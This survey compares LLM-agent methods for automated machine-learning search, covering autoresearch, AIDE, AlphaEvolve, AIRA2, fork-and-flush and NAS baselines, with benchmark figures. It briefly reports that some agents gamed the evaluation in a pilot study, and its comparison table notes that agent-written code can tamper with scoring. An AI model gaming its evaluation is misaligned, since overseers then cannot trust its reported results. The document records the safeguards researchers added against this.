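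Starting from the initial score of about 0.991, one iteration might go like this:

1. The agent reads `train.py` and the log of earlier experiments. Each training step currently processes 524,288 tokens. The agent proposes a smaller batch, which would allow more steps in the same time.
2. It edits `train.py` to halve the batch to 262,144 tokens.
3. It runs the script. Training stops after five minutes, and the evaluation code computes the score on the validation text.
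4. Suppose the score is 0.986. The agent keeps the edit, and the next experiment starts from the new file. If the score had been 0.993, the agent would have restored the old file. In both cases it adds the result to the log.

This gives about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. Karpathy's own agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials, according to Ferreira and colleagues. Under its instructions, the agent should also value simplicity, rejecting small gains that need complicated code and keeping changes that remove code without hurting the score.

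Computer scientists call this kind of search hill climbing, because it keeps one candidate and moves only to better ones. It can get stuck when two changes help only in combination. For example, a deeper model might need a lower learning rate to improve results, but that rate might do worse at the old depth. Hill climbing would then reject both changes if it tested them separately. A language model can avoid this by making both changes in one edit, but the loop doesn't require it to try.

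### Greedy tree search in AIDE

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe an agent that keeps every program it has tried. AIDE stores them in a tree, where each node is a complete Python script with its score and each edge leads from a script to a modified version of it. Step $n$ of the search is

$$s_n=f\big(s,\Sigma(T_{n-1})\big),\qquad v_n=h(s_n),\qquad s\leftarrow\pi(T_n).$$

Here $s$ is the script to start from and $\Sigma(T_{n-1})$ is a summary of the tree so far. The language model $f$ writes the new script $s_n$, the evaluator $h$ gives it the score $v_n$, and the rule $\pi$ picks the next starting point from the enlarged tree $T_n$.

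The rule $\pi$ is ordinary code, with no language model in it. If the tree has too few first drafts, AIDE writes another from scratch. Otherwise, if a script has crashed and has repair attempts left, AIDE debugs it. Otherwise, it usually improves the best working script. The prompt for an improvement asks for exactly one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser, so that the new score measures the effect of that change. The summary lists scores, settings and debugging hints but leaves out the full logs, which would eventually overfill the prompt.

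The initial drafts make the search a little broader than autoresearch's. After that, the search is greedy, so a draft that starts in second place usually gets no further work, even if it had more room to improve.

AIDE did better than two other early agents, OpenHands and MLAB, when OpenAI tested them on MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 machine learning competitions from Kaggle. When all three used GPT-4o as the language model, AIDE won a medal in 8.7% of attempts, OpenHands in 4.4% and MLAB in 0.8%. Switching AIDE to o1-preview, a stronger model at the time, raised its rate to 16.9%, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice between AIDE and OpenHands.

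Jiang and colleagues also compared AIDE with H2O, a classical AutoML tool, on 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data. On average, AIDE beat 51% of the human entrants and H2O beat 35%. But H2O searched for only ten minutes per competition, so more time might have narrowed the gap.

### Staged tree search in AI Scientist-v2

AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana AI, produces whole research papers, so its experiments have to do more than raise a score. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, divide its search into four stages:

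| Stage | Work | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build a minimal prototype | A prototype runs |
| 2 | Tune its hyperparameters | Training curves converge and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| 3 | Carry out the research plan | The stage's budget runs out |
| 4 | Remove or change components to see which ones matter | The stage's budget runs out |

Each stage is a tree search that expands several nodes in parallel. The system picks a crashed script to repair with a fixed probability, and otherwise picks a working script to improve. A language model chooses among the working scripts based on their scores, how training progressed and the quality of their plots. A second model, which can read images, checks the plots and sends scripts with unclear or misleading plots back for repair. At the end of a stage, a language model selects the best script as the root of the next stage. The system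 then reruns that script with different random seeds to measure how much its results vary.

A language model also helps decide where to start. It can consider information that a single score omits, such as whether a model was still improving when training stopped. But its choices are harder to check than AIDE's because nobody can recompute them from the scores. Yamada and colleagues submitted three generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. That result reflects the idea generation and writing as well as the search.

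*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs on 15 medical prediction tasks, giving every agent the same language model, Qwen3.8 Flash, and 12 hours per run. It tested the tool autoresearch by giving autoresearch's instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and also tested Codex without them. On a scale where 0 means no better than uninformative predictions and 1 is perfect, autoresearch scored 0.518, plain Codex 0.517, AIDE 0.474 and AI Scientist-v2 0.355. AI Scientist-v2 lost points because 12 of its 45 runs ended in invalid submissions. Without those runs, it scored 0.467.

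The instruction to keep or revert each change therefore added almost nothing to what Codex did by itself. The two tree searches did worse, but this may not be because of their search rules, since they also use different software to write and debug code.

### Evolution in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Evolutionary agents keep a population of programs and continue to develop several of them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, Google DeepMind's FunSearch. The user supplies a scoring function and a program skeleton, and the language model writes only the most important part. One problem was to find a large cap set, which is a set of points with no three on a line, on a grid where each coordinate takes three values. The skeleton adds points one at a time in order of priority, and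 the model writes the function that assigns the priorities.

FunSearch puts two programs from the population in each prompt. It labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, then adds the empty header of version 2 for the model to complete. The prompt therefore shows an improvement for the model to continue.

To keep the population varied, FunSearch divides it into islands that evolve separately. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program on a randomly chosen surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs that have the same scores on every test input, and chooses group $i$, with overall score $s_i$, with probability

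$$P_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/T)}.$$

The lower the temperature $T$, the more the choice concentrates on the highest scores. FunSearch lowers $T$ gradually as an island gains programs, then resets it and repeats the cycle. Within a group, it is more likely to pick shorter programs.

FunSearch uses a language model in place of the random mutations in older evolutionary methods. People had to design those mutations for each problem, and useful ones for program code were hard to find. A language model has learned common patterns from human code, so its changes are more likely to be useful. Even so, Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought their model used little of the context and mainly supplied varied programs with an occasional interesting idea. FunSearch needed about a million samples from the model, and only 4 of 140 runs found its cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, which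 was larger than any known before.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) relies more on the language model. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. The model replies with passages to find and replace in the parent. The system applies these edits, scores the new program and stores it. In one example, the parent is an image classifier with an accuracy of 0.862, and the prompt also includes an earlier classifier that scored 0.796. The model replies that the network needs more capacity and regularisation, adds layers and changes the optimiser.

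AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines, while FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20. It also needs thousands of samples instead of millions, which makes it practical to spend hours evaluating each program. Its database combines islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that keeps the best candidate of each kind. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising several scores often improved the one they cared about. They suggest this is because programs that excel on different measures work in different ways, which gives the model more varied examples.

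AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. Google DeepMind did not release the system's code, but *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists open-source systems of the same kind, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Another open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

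### Parent selection in AIRA₂

AIRA₂, a research agent from Meta, chooses parents by rank. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, sort the $N$ programs in the population by score and give the best one rank 1. The chance that a program becomes the parent is proportional to a weight $w_r$, which depends on its rank $r$ and a temperature $T$:

$$p_r=\frac{w_r}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_N},\qquad w_r=(N+1-r)^{1/T}.$$

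In a population of five, the terms in brackets are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, these are also the weights, so the best program has a probability of 5/15. AIRA₂ uses a temperature of 0.2, which raises each term to the fifth power and makes the weights 3,125, 1,024, 243, 32 and 1.

| Rank | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 23.1% |
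| 3 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 0.02% |

The same temperature is much less greedy in a large population. With 100 programs and $T=0.2$, the best program is chosen as the parent only 5.8% of the time, and one of the top ten is chosen 47% of the time. Like CMA-ES, the rule depends only on the order of the scores. The same temperature can therefore work for tasks with very different scoring scales, whereas FunSearch's formula needs a temperature that suits the size of the scores.

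As soon as one of its GPUs becomes free, without waiting for the others to finish, AIRA₂ draws a parent program and gives it to an agent to modify. In 15% of cases, it draws two parents and asks the agent to combine them. Before submitting a new program, the agent can inspect the data, run small experiments and fix errors.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then tested whether evolution helped. On 30 competitions from MLE-bench, they compared AIRA₂ with a version in which agents on eight GPUs wrote each solution from scratch, with no parent solution and no memory of earlier attempts. This version then submitted the solution that had scored best on hidden validation data. They measured performance by percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human competitors that the agent beat.

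| Mean percentile rank after | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution on eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Independent attempts on eight GPUs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Evolution on one GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Independent attempts gained 1.2 points in the last 48 hours, while evolution on eight GPUs gained 4.2. By the end, eight GPUs running independent attempts did little better than one GPU running evolution. Evolution's advantage over independent attempts grew from 5.2 to 10.8 points, though the exact size of each gap is uncertain because the standard errors are 3 to 4 points.

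This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps. It does not show whether the selection formula helps, because the independent agents lost all access to earlier work, not just the rule for choosing parents. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which sophisticated search rules did not significantly beat greedy ones, although noisy evaluation may have hidden a difference.

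### What replaces the surrogate model

None of these agents fits a surrogate to the scores, as Bayesian optimisation does. In simplified form, they draw the next candidate from the language model:

$$c_t\sim p_\theta\big(c\mid \text{task},\ \text{parent},\ S(\mathcal{H}_{t-1})\big).$$

The weights $\theta$ contain what the model learned in training and stay fixed during the search. So new results affect the next proposal only through the choice of parent and $S(\mathcal{H}_{t-1})$, the part of the history that the system puts in the prompt.

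| System | Where the next experiment starts | What the model sees of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | The incumbent | The conversation so far and a log of results |
| AIDE | Usually the best working script | A summary of scores, settings and errors |
| AI Scientist-v2 | A script that a language model prefers, or a crashed one | The parent's results and errors |
| FunSearch | Two programs from one island | Those two programs, in order of score |
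| AlphaEvolve | A parent from the database | The parent, other programs and their scores |
| AIRA₂ | One or two parents drawn by rank | The parents and information about their runs |

Jiang and colleagues argue that the model's knowledge from training narrows the search to promising programs and so reduces the number of trials needed. However, the loop has no explicit estimate of uncertainty, so a researcher who wants more exploration cannot increase the weight on $\sigma$, as they could in Bayesian optimisation. They have to use less direct controls, such as the number of first drafts, the selection temperature or the wording of the prompt.

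Putting the trial history in the prompt also does not guarantee that the model will learn from it. Ferreira and colleagues gave their language models the full list of trials, including the failures, and a warning about memory limits. They tested two versions of LLAMBO, a method that uses a language model as the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. With a 27-billion-parameter model, 48% and 61% of the trials ran out of memory. These rates were similar to that of random search, which ignores the history, and far higher than that of TPE.

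Another agent in the same study had the opposite problem and barely changed its settings from one trial to the next. The average distance between consecutive trials was 0.057, compared with 0.413 for TPE and 1.382 for random search. This agent also chose settings from the full history, and only 1% of its trials ran out of memory. It seems to have avoided failures largely by staying close to settings that already worked.

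### Agents that settle on one idea

Agents that edit code can get stuck in a similar way. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas et al., Microsoft Research, October 2026) reports eight runs of the same agent on one programming problem. The final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the weaker runs did not catch up even with much more compute. To see why, the team repeatedly asked a language model which of two programs was closer in approach to a third, and used the answers to map the programs. Most runs stayed in one small region of the map, which the team calls an "idea basin". The agent kept refining its early idea and rarely tried a different one.

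The map depends on how a language model assesses similarity, but it seems to capture real structure. Across five tasks, it agreed with 85% of held-out judgements, compared with 56% for a rule based only on which run each program came from.

Their remedy has two parts. Forking starts several copies of the agent and later continues with the one that scores best. Flushing deletes the agent's conversation but keeps its files, so the new copies inherit the code without the reasoning that led to it. Fork-and-flush does both on a fixed schedule:

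1. Start four agents with empty workspaces, give each about 6% of the budget, and keep the best.
2. Let that agent work alone until the search has used 33% of the budget.
3. Make four copies of its files, each with a fresh conversation. Give each copy another 6% of the budget and keep the best.
4. Let the winner work alone, repeat the fork at 66%, and let the last winner use the remaining budget.

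Twelve branches at 6% each use 72% of the budget, so the line of work that survives receives only about 46%. The rest goes to branches that the search discards.

The tests covered 13 long tasks, including packing shapes, scheduling jobs and designing a small image classifier. Cai and colleagues compared fork-and-flush with one long run and with the best of four independent runs, giving each method the same total budget on a task. They rescaled the scores on each task to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. Fork-and-flush scored 0.78, the best of four runs 0.54 and the single run 0.47. Tests of each part on 11 of the tasks suggest that both are useful:

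| Method | Average rescaled score on 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.45 |
| Flushing only | 0.55 |
| Forking only | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.71 |

The rescaled averages make some small gains look large. Fork-and-flush raised the mean from 72.59 to 72.81 on one task, but from 23.71 to 57.46 on another. It had the highest mean on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a code-breaking problem, where the single run averaged 155.3 and fork-and-flush averaged 144.6. A longer uninterrupted effort may have helped more on that task than trying other ideas.

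One run on a shape-packing task shows how the method can help. After a late fork, three of the four new branches stayed close to the old solution. The fourth moved about 43 times as far as a typical step between submissions, into a different region of the map. No single run had moved more than 4.4 times the typical step after the first quarter of its budget. The search continued from the fourth branch and finished at 93.9, while single runs had a median of 84.6.

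The agents in the single runs periodically replaced their old conversation with a summary, but they still got stuck. This suggests that a summary can preserve an agent's commitment to an idea, although the study did not test what in the summary has that effect. AIRA₂'s experiment showed the value of inheriting earlier programs. The fork-and-flush result suggests that an agent may do better if it inherits the programs without the conversation that produced them.

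Better models may not make repeated runs more consistent. Cai and colleagues gave three language models logic puzzles of increasing size and found that repeated runs differed most when a model did about half as well as a strong classical solver. On very easy or very hard puzzles, the runs gave similar results. They expect researchers to give stronger models harder problems, which would keep many runs in the middle range, where the early choice of idea matters most.

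## Deciding what the search may change

An agent can only try ideas that its search space allows, so someone has to decide in advance which parts of the training program the search may change. The choices range from a fixed list of settings, each with a range of values, like Auto-WEKA's 786 hyperparameters, to letting an agent such as autoresearch rewrite the whole training script.

*A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) describes one option in between. The agents may rewrite one block of code, while everything else stays fixed. A person chooses the block and supplies a software contract, which sets the rules the new code must follow.

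| | Fixed list of settings | Free editing of code |
|---|---|---|
| Possible candidates | Combinations the designer listed | Any program the agent can write |
| Source of new ideas | The designer, before the search | The agent, during the search |
| Random baseline | Easy to sample | No obvious distribution to sample from |
| Cost of a trial | Computing time | Computing time and language-model calls |
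| Main risk | The best candidates are not on the list | Most possible programs are bad, and some tamper with the scoring |

In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), a language-model agent working on the autoresearch task first enlarged the network and then added a sparse memory, a mechanism it came up with during the search. The classical optimisers tested by Ferreira and colleagues could not have added one, because they searched a fixed list of 14 hyperparameters and no setting of those produces a sparse memory. The agent rebalanced the rest of the network around the new part, and its score levelled off at about 0.956 bits per byte. The best classical optimiser averaged 0.977, but the two experiments may have differed in hardware and budget, so the size of the gap means little.

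However, free editing does not always give the best results. When Ferreira and colleagues let agents edit the code, the agents still finished behind the best classical optimisers. In *Large Discovery Models*, a version of the agent that also used a surrogate model reached 0.934, so the agent alone had missed better programs.

### What NAS gained from its search spaces

NAS researchers had to learn that a good result may come from the designer's choices and not from the search. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight NAS methods on five image datasets. For each method, they drew eight random architectures from its search space and trained them with the method's own code. They then ran the search eight times, trained the architectures it found in the same way, and calculated the relative improvement in test accuracy:

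$$\mathrm{RI}=100\times\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{search}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Both groups of architectures had the same search space and training recipe, so RI measures only what the search added. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from −0.48% to 0.74%. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the search did worse than the average random architecture. Only PDARTS did better on all five datasets.

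Yang and colleagues examined the DARTS search space more closely to find out where the high accuracies came from. A DARTS network stacks many copies of a small block called a cell. The search chooses the operations and connections inside the cell, while people choose the number of cells and how they fit together.

| Change | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of the eight search methods instead of random architectures | 0.69 points |
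| Most elaborate training recipe instead of the simplest | More than 3 points |
| Deliberately poor operations instead of the usual ones | 0.18 points |
| A different random seed for the same architecture | 0.13 points on average, up to 0.39 |

The elaborate recipe included data augmentation, longer training and wider layers. With it, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

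Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random DARTS architectures with the usual recipe. The worst reached 96.18% accuracy, the best 97.56% and the average 97.03%. A search that found the best of the 214 would have gained only about half a percentage point over the average one, because the search space's designers had already excluded almost everything that works badly.

A search space that contains mostly good networks is useful to anyone who just needs one. But it makes search methods hard to compare, because even a weak method will return a good architecture. Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers report the mean and standard deviation of a random sample from any new search space, and give results both with and without training tricks. They also recommend broader spaces that include bad networks as well as good ones, since a narrow space limits the search to what experts already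 know.

### AutoML-Zero and the cost of an open space

A few months later, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) described a search over complete learning algorithms. Each candidate is a program with three functions. `Setup` initialises the variables, `Predict` produces an output for an example, and `Learn` updates the variables after seeing the correct answer. The programs combine 65 mathematical operations, nearly all at high-school level, such as adding two vectors. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

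Good programs are rare in this space. Real and colleagues began with linear regression, one of the simplest learning problems, and made the search easier by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the length of each function. Still, only about 1 in 10 million random programs matched a standard method, so random search would need about 30 million trials for a 95% chance of finding one. AutoML-Zero's tasks were so small that it could score up to 10,000 programs per second on one processor core. At that rate, 30 million trials would take about 50 minutes. At autoresearch's five minutes per trial, they would take about 285 years.

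Ageing evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this problem, and its advantage grew on harder ones. When a small neural network generated the data, random search found no solution, but evolution did. When one program had to learn 100 such tasks, evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight in a network should change.

The team then allowed many more operations, started from empty programs and ran the search on 10,000 processor cores. The programs had to distinguish between two classes of CIFAR-10 images. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on test data, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer neural network the team had tuned with the same total computing power. The program included several techniques that researchers had already invented, such as normalising gradients and combining the weights from different training steps.

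By the standards of 2020, however, 84% accuracy on two classes was poor. Human-designed networks had long sorted CIFAR-10 images into all ten classes with an error below 4%. They relied on convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image, and AutoML-Zero's programs could not express it. So the designers had limited even this very open search space, partly without intending to.

The evolved programs also needed manual work. Sometimes a formula happened to produce a good learning rate on the search tasks but would not do so on other tasks. The researchers had to find these formulas and replace them with constants before they could tune the program for new data.

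A language model makes an open space much easier to search, since its edits resemble working code and it can write a convolution in one line. But a model that draws on familiar code may also stick to familiar changes, such as adjusting the learning rate. If agents with free access to the code mostly tune hyperparameters, a classical optimiser could do the same work for less money.

### Architecture and settings in 10,469 experiments

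Li set out to test this with the dashcam study. The agents' list of options included six backbones and five encoders. A backbone is a pretrained network that turns video frames into numerical features, and an encoder combines these features over time. Li grouped the experiments by backbone and encoder and calculated how much of the variation in scores lay between the groups:

$$\eta^{2}=\frac{\sum_{g}n_{g}(\bar{y}_{g}-\bar{y})^{2}}{\sum_{g}\sum_{i\in g}(y_{i}-\bar{y})^{2}}.$$

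Here $y_i$ is the score of experiment $i$, $\bar{y}_g$ is the mean of the $n_g$ experiments in group $g$, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall mean. For 838 experiments run after the team fixed several bugs, $\eta^2$ was 0.94, which is the source of Li's 94% figure for architecture. Differences within an architecture, which Li attributes to hyperparameters, explained the other 6%.

The figure cannot show that the agents were doing real architecture search, as Li concludes, because it depends on which experiments are in the sample. Suppose an agent tries a poor architecture twice and scores 0.54 and 0.56, then switches to a good one and scores 0.89 and 0.91. Architecture explains over 99% of the variation. If the agent then runs 100 more experiments on the good architecture and changes only the learning rate, architecture will still explain most of the variation, even though nearly all the experiments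 were tuning. When Li took ten experiments from each of 11 groups, architecture's share fell to 50%.

Nearly all of the effect came from the backbone. Among experiments with V-JEPA 2, the only backbone on the list designed for video, the choice of encoder explained just 3.5% of the variation. Choosing V-JEPA 2 was important, but it was one of only six options, so a random search would have had an 84% chance of trying it within ten experiments. On a second collision dataset, architecture explained 75% of the variation and a different backbone performed best, though this result is based on 31 experiments.

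Li's other results give some credit to both kinds of change. Four of the five best configurations came directly from the agents, and the fifth came from an automatic sweep over hyperparameters. Such sweeps made up 7.6% of all experiments but 13% of the top 100. The agents also did better than random draws from the same space, scoring 0.985 after 50 experiments compared with 0.965. (Both figures are above the study's headline best of 0.9245, so they presumably come from a different measurement.)

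The bugs show another drawback of limiting agents to a list. For much of the study, the training code ignored the agents' choices of loss function and feature-pooling method. Another bug made the system evaluate 8,730 experiments on contaminated data. The best recorded score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245 as people found and fixed four such bugs. The agents could repair runs that crashed, but they had no check that a finished run had used the settings they asked for.

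### Hyperparameter tuning and free editing in AGENT4SCI

A more direct test is to take an agent that may edit anything, restrict it to hyperparameters, and measure how much of the gain disappears. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs this test on AGENT4SCI, a set of 20 scientific benchmarks with 25 tasks in 11 fields, from genomics to cosmology. For each one, the team reproduced the best model in the original publication. The agent then received that model with its paper, code, training data and, where available, validation data. It had 12 hours and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs to improve the model without human help.

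A separate agent scored the result on test data that the first agent could not access, and a third checked the records for cheating. Zhong and colleagues added both precautions after agents gamed the evaluation in a pilot study. They measured success as the percentage improvement over the reproduced model.

| Agent | Mean improvement on 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.6% |
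| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.4% |

On every benchmark, at least one agent improved on the published model. But the averages are a poor guide to a typical result, because two benchmarks account for more than half of Opus's total improvement. Opus's median improvement was 5.6%. The main results come from a single run per agent and task, so Zhong and colleagues advise against using them to rank the agents.

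The team then sorted the agents' changes into seven categories. For Opus, the most common were hyperparameter tuning, at 56%, and architecture changes, at 44%. These figures are probably the share of tasks on which each kind of change was prominent, since every published percentage is a multiple of 4%, which is one task in 25. Changes that drew on the scientific problem were rare. Zhong and colleagues describe the gains as engineering rather than research.

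That makes it sound as if a classical optimiser could have done most of this. To check, they reran Opus on six benchmarks with the same hardware and time, but let it change only the hyperparameters in the original configuration, not the loss function, the backbone or any other part of the structure. Opus could use random search and TPE to choose the values.

| Benchmark | Earlier tuning of the starting model | Free editing, main run | Free editing, mean of four runs | Hyperparameters only |
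|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFDelta (power grids) | Systematic search | 64.4% | 47.9% | 4.6% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Systematic search | 46.4% | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Systematic search | 11.9% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | None reported | 7.4% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| DART-Eval (DNA sequences) | None reported | 6.1% | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| ATAT (astronomical events) | Tuned on validation data | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

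Both findings can be true because the first is about the number of changes and the second is about their effect. An agent may adjust the learning rate dozens of times for small gains and replace the model once for a large one. On Mars-Bench, much of the improvement came from replacing the RetinaNet object detector with Faster R-CNN, which raised the score for detecting volcanic cones from 16.5 to 30.4.

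The starting models matter too. The original researchers had already run hyperparameter searches on PFDelta, Mars-Bench and CheMixHub, so there was little left to gain from another. Tuning alone recovered about a tenth of the free agent's improvement on these three, and nearly half on TIDMAD and DART-Eval, whose starting models had fixed hyperparameters. This pattern is what one would expect, but six benchmarks are too few to establish a rule.

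Structural changes also create new things to tune. In PFDelta, a model predicts the state of an electrical grid, and the score measures how far its predictions violate the physical balance of power. Opus added a version of this score to the training loss. It then changed the weight of the original loss term from 0.1 to 0.3 and adopted a new learning-rate schedule. The last two changes count as hyperparameter tuning, but the best weight depends on what else is in the loss, so the restricted agent was solving a different problem.

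Opus found this reformulation in only two of its four runs, and those runs improved the score by about 65%. The other two improved it by 29% and 33%, still far more than tuning alone achieved.

Agents with full freedom may also use little of it. Zhong and colleagues found that the agents often tried varied ideas at first, then spent the remaining hours adjusting learning rates and random seeds around the first success. The team then instructed the agents to review the literature, try ambitious ideas first and check every hour whether they had drifted into tuning. With these instructions, Opus's mean improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and Codex's from 4.4% to 8.1%. The team wrote the instructions after studying failures on the same benchmarks, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

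### Letting an agent write the search space

Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, so anyone could have listed it among the detectors for a classical optimiser to try on this benchmark, but nobody had. This suggests using the agent to write a longer list and leaving the search to the optimiser.

Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, tested this approach on tabular data, where each example is a row of a table. It has three steps:

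1. A person divides an existing model into modules, such as data preprocessing, architecture and training procedure.
2. An agent writes alternative code for each module and tests it on artificial data. It never sees the datasets on which the model will be used.
3. For each new dataset, TPE chooses one version of every module and tunes the numerical hyperparameters at the same time.

For a simple neural network on regression tasks, the agent wrote 61 alternatives across ten parts of the program. Together with the original versions, they give about 48 million combinations. An agent that edits one file would have to reach each combination separately.

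Sergazinov and colleagues compared the extended search spaces with the standard ones for five kinds of model on 45 datasets, using the same number of trials for each wherever they tuned both. The extended spaces improved results by 0.6% on average, and by 2.0% on small and medium regression datasets. The exception was RealMLP, whose developers had already optimised its defaults across many datasets. It gained almost nothing on regression and lost 0.8% on medium and large classification datasets.

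They also ran the autoresearch loop on four of the datasets. The agent started from the simple neural network and could edit almost anything in the training script, including the architecture and loss. Each method had 50 trials per dataset.

| Method | Adult (higher is better) | Churn (higher is better) | California (lower is better) | House (lower is better) | Mean change from classical HPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
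| Classical HPO, standard space | 0.8626 | 0.8599 | 0.4584 | 31,361 | – |
| Free code editing | 0.8604 | 0.8560 | 0.4589 | 31,265 | −0.1% |
| Classical HPO, agent-written space | 0.8671 | 0.8621 | 0.4532 | 30,335 | +1.3% |

Unrestricted editing cost $20–50 per dataset in language-model calls and did about as well as ordinary hyperparameter optimisation. Writing the extended space cost about $10 per model, and the space could then be reused for any number of datasets.

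The comparison is small, though. Free editing had only one run per dataset, and most of the 1.3% comes from the House dataset, where the improvement was 3.3%. On Churn, the advantage of the agent-written space disappeared in the main experiment with 200 trials, where the standard space scored 0.8611 and the extended one 0.8600.

Sergazinov and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods search. The autoresearch agent tested one edit at a time and soon settled on a few techniques. It was also choosing numerical settings such as the learning rate, which had a large effect on the score and which TPE handles well. The researchers did not test these explanations separately, but two other experiments suggest that having many options helps. The best combination of modules differed across all 18 regression datasets. When TPE had only eight of the agent's alternatives, chosen at random,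 the average gain on 18 datasets was 0.4%, compared with 1.2% for the full set.

The result also depends on which search space the agent happens to write. Sergazinov and colleagues had two agents each generate the space for the simple network five times. All ten versions beat the standard space on average, by between 0.3% and 1.4%. The version in their main experiments gained 1.3%, near the top of that range, so a typical user should expect somewhat less.

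Free editing may have done so much better in AGENT4SCI because there were more gains to find outside the original list. Opus could replace a whole detector, whereas the tabular experiment required the agent to keep the same family of model. The tabular network was also a strong design that specialists had already refined, so there was less room for large structural gains.

An agent-written list also has gaps, because the agent writes the modules without seeing the dataset and so can suggest only techniques that might help with many problems. The PFDelta reformulation, by contrast, depended on knowing that the data described a power grid. An agent could write a separate list for each problem, but it would then need access to the problem, and the cost of writing the list would no longer be spread over many datasets. Sergazinov and colleagues think this may be worthwhile for a large private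 dataset. They also warn that people must check agent-written modules for bugs before using them.

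## Comparing search methods at equal cost

In the tabular experiment, free code editing and classical HPO had the same number of trials, but code editing had the added cost of language-model calls. Whether the comparison was fair depends on which costs count and what else the two methods shared. NAS researchers met the same problem in the late 2010s, when new methods seemed to beat random search easily but few papers had tested random search properly.

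### Random search against NAS methods

ENAS and DARTS were two of the leading NAS methods in 2018. The ENAS paper compared its search with a single random architecture. The DARTS paper used 8 random architectures on Penn Treebank, a language task, and 24 on CIFAR-10. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tried a stronger form of random search called ASHA, which trains many random architectures briefly, gives the best quarter four times as much training, and repeats. On Penn Treebank, it tested more than 300 architectures in 2 GPU-days, the same total as DARTS.

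| Search method | Penn Treebank, test perplexity | CIFAR-10, mean test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping (ASHA) | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

Lower is better in both columns, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The two plain random searches on Penn Treebank each used 2 GPU-days, but the one with early stopping closed 3.0 of the 3.5 points between the published random search and DARTS. On CIFAR-10, early stopping closed about half of the gap. The search in the last row scores random architectures with the shared weights of one large network, as DARTS does, but doesn't use DARTS's method of choosing between them. It did about as well as DARTS on both tasks.

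Some of that last result was luck. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the shared-weights search with new random seeds, its perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, which put it behind ASHA. They also found that nobody could exactly reproduce any of the 12 recent NAS papers they checked from major conferences. Even the papers that came with code left out the random seeds.

Their conclusion suggests a useful unit for comparing search methods, the "multiple of random search", which is how many times as much compute random search needs as the method does to reach the same score. A method with a multiple of 1 is no more efficient than random search.

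### Rules for a fair comparison

Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, turned findings like these into a checklist of 14 recommendations. Adapted to LLM agents, and with a common starting point added, the ones about comparisons come down to six rules:

| Rule | What it means for an LLM agent |
|---|---|
| Same starting point | Every method begins from the same program or default settings |
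| Same search space and training code | If only the agent may edit code, the result measures that freedom as well as the agent |
| Same tuning effort | Work on the prompt and tools counts as tuning |
| Same budget, enforced by software | The budget or the report includes language-model calls as well as GPU time |
| Several seeds | The team repeats the whole search and reports the mean and spread |
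| Random baselines | Random search gets the full budget wherever someone can define it |

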